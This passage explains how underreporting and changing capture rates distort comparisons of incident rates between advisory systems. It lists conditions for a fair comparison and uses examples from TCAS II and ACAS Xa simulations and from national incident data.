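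Using trends avoids the need to know the capture rate (the share of cases reported), provided that it stays constant. If staff had reported 40% of cases in the first year and 20% in the second, the true number would have risen from 100 to 300, and harm per patient by 50%. Publicity can make this method unreliable because it changes reporting from one year to the next. The proposal is also designed to compare one kind of harm across two periods, so it can show that two products are both improving without showing which is safer.

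### What a fair comparison requires

A comparison between two advisory systems should meet these conditions:

- Both use the same definition of an incident, and the definition does not depend on either system's alerts.
- Reviewers apply it without knowing which system was involved.
- Someone has measured the capture rate for both systems, for example by auditing a random sample of cases, or the events come from a recording that misses very few.
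- The unit of exposure follows the danger, covers the same users and period as the incidents, and leaves out time when the system was off.
- The analyst compares like conditions with like, including the training and workload of the users, and publishes the rate for each condition.
- Each rate belongs to one software version and one alert threshold.
- The difference comes with an interval, and there are enough events for the interval to be informative.

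Few comparisons from service data involve systems with the same incident capture, exposure and operating conditions. EUROCONTROL's simulations of TCAS II and ACAS Xa kept all three identical by giving both systems the same encounters and the same simulated pilots. How well the results apply to real operations depends on how closely those encounters and pilots match real ones.

When capture rates are unknown, an analyst can still calculate how large a difference in reporting would reverse the ranking. Systems X and Y had recorded rates of 4.0 and 3.2, so Y is safer only if X's capture rate is less than 1.25 times Y's. In the 2003 data, the UK's rate was 1.9 times Germany's, which a moderate difference in reporting would be enough to explain. Belgium's rate was 37 times France's. If the true rates were equal and Belgium captured all its events, France must have captured less than 3% of its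 own.
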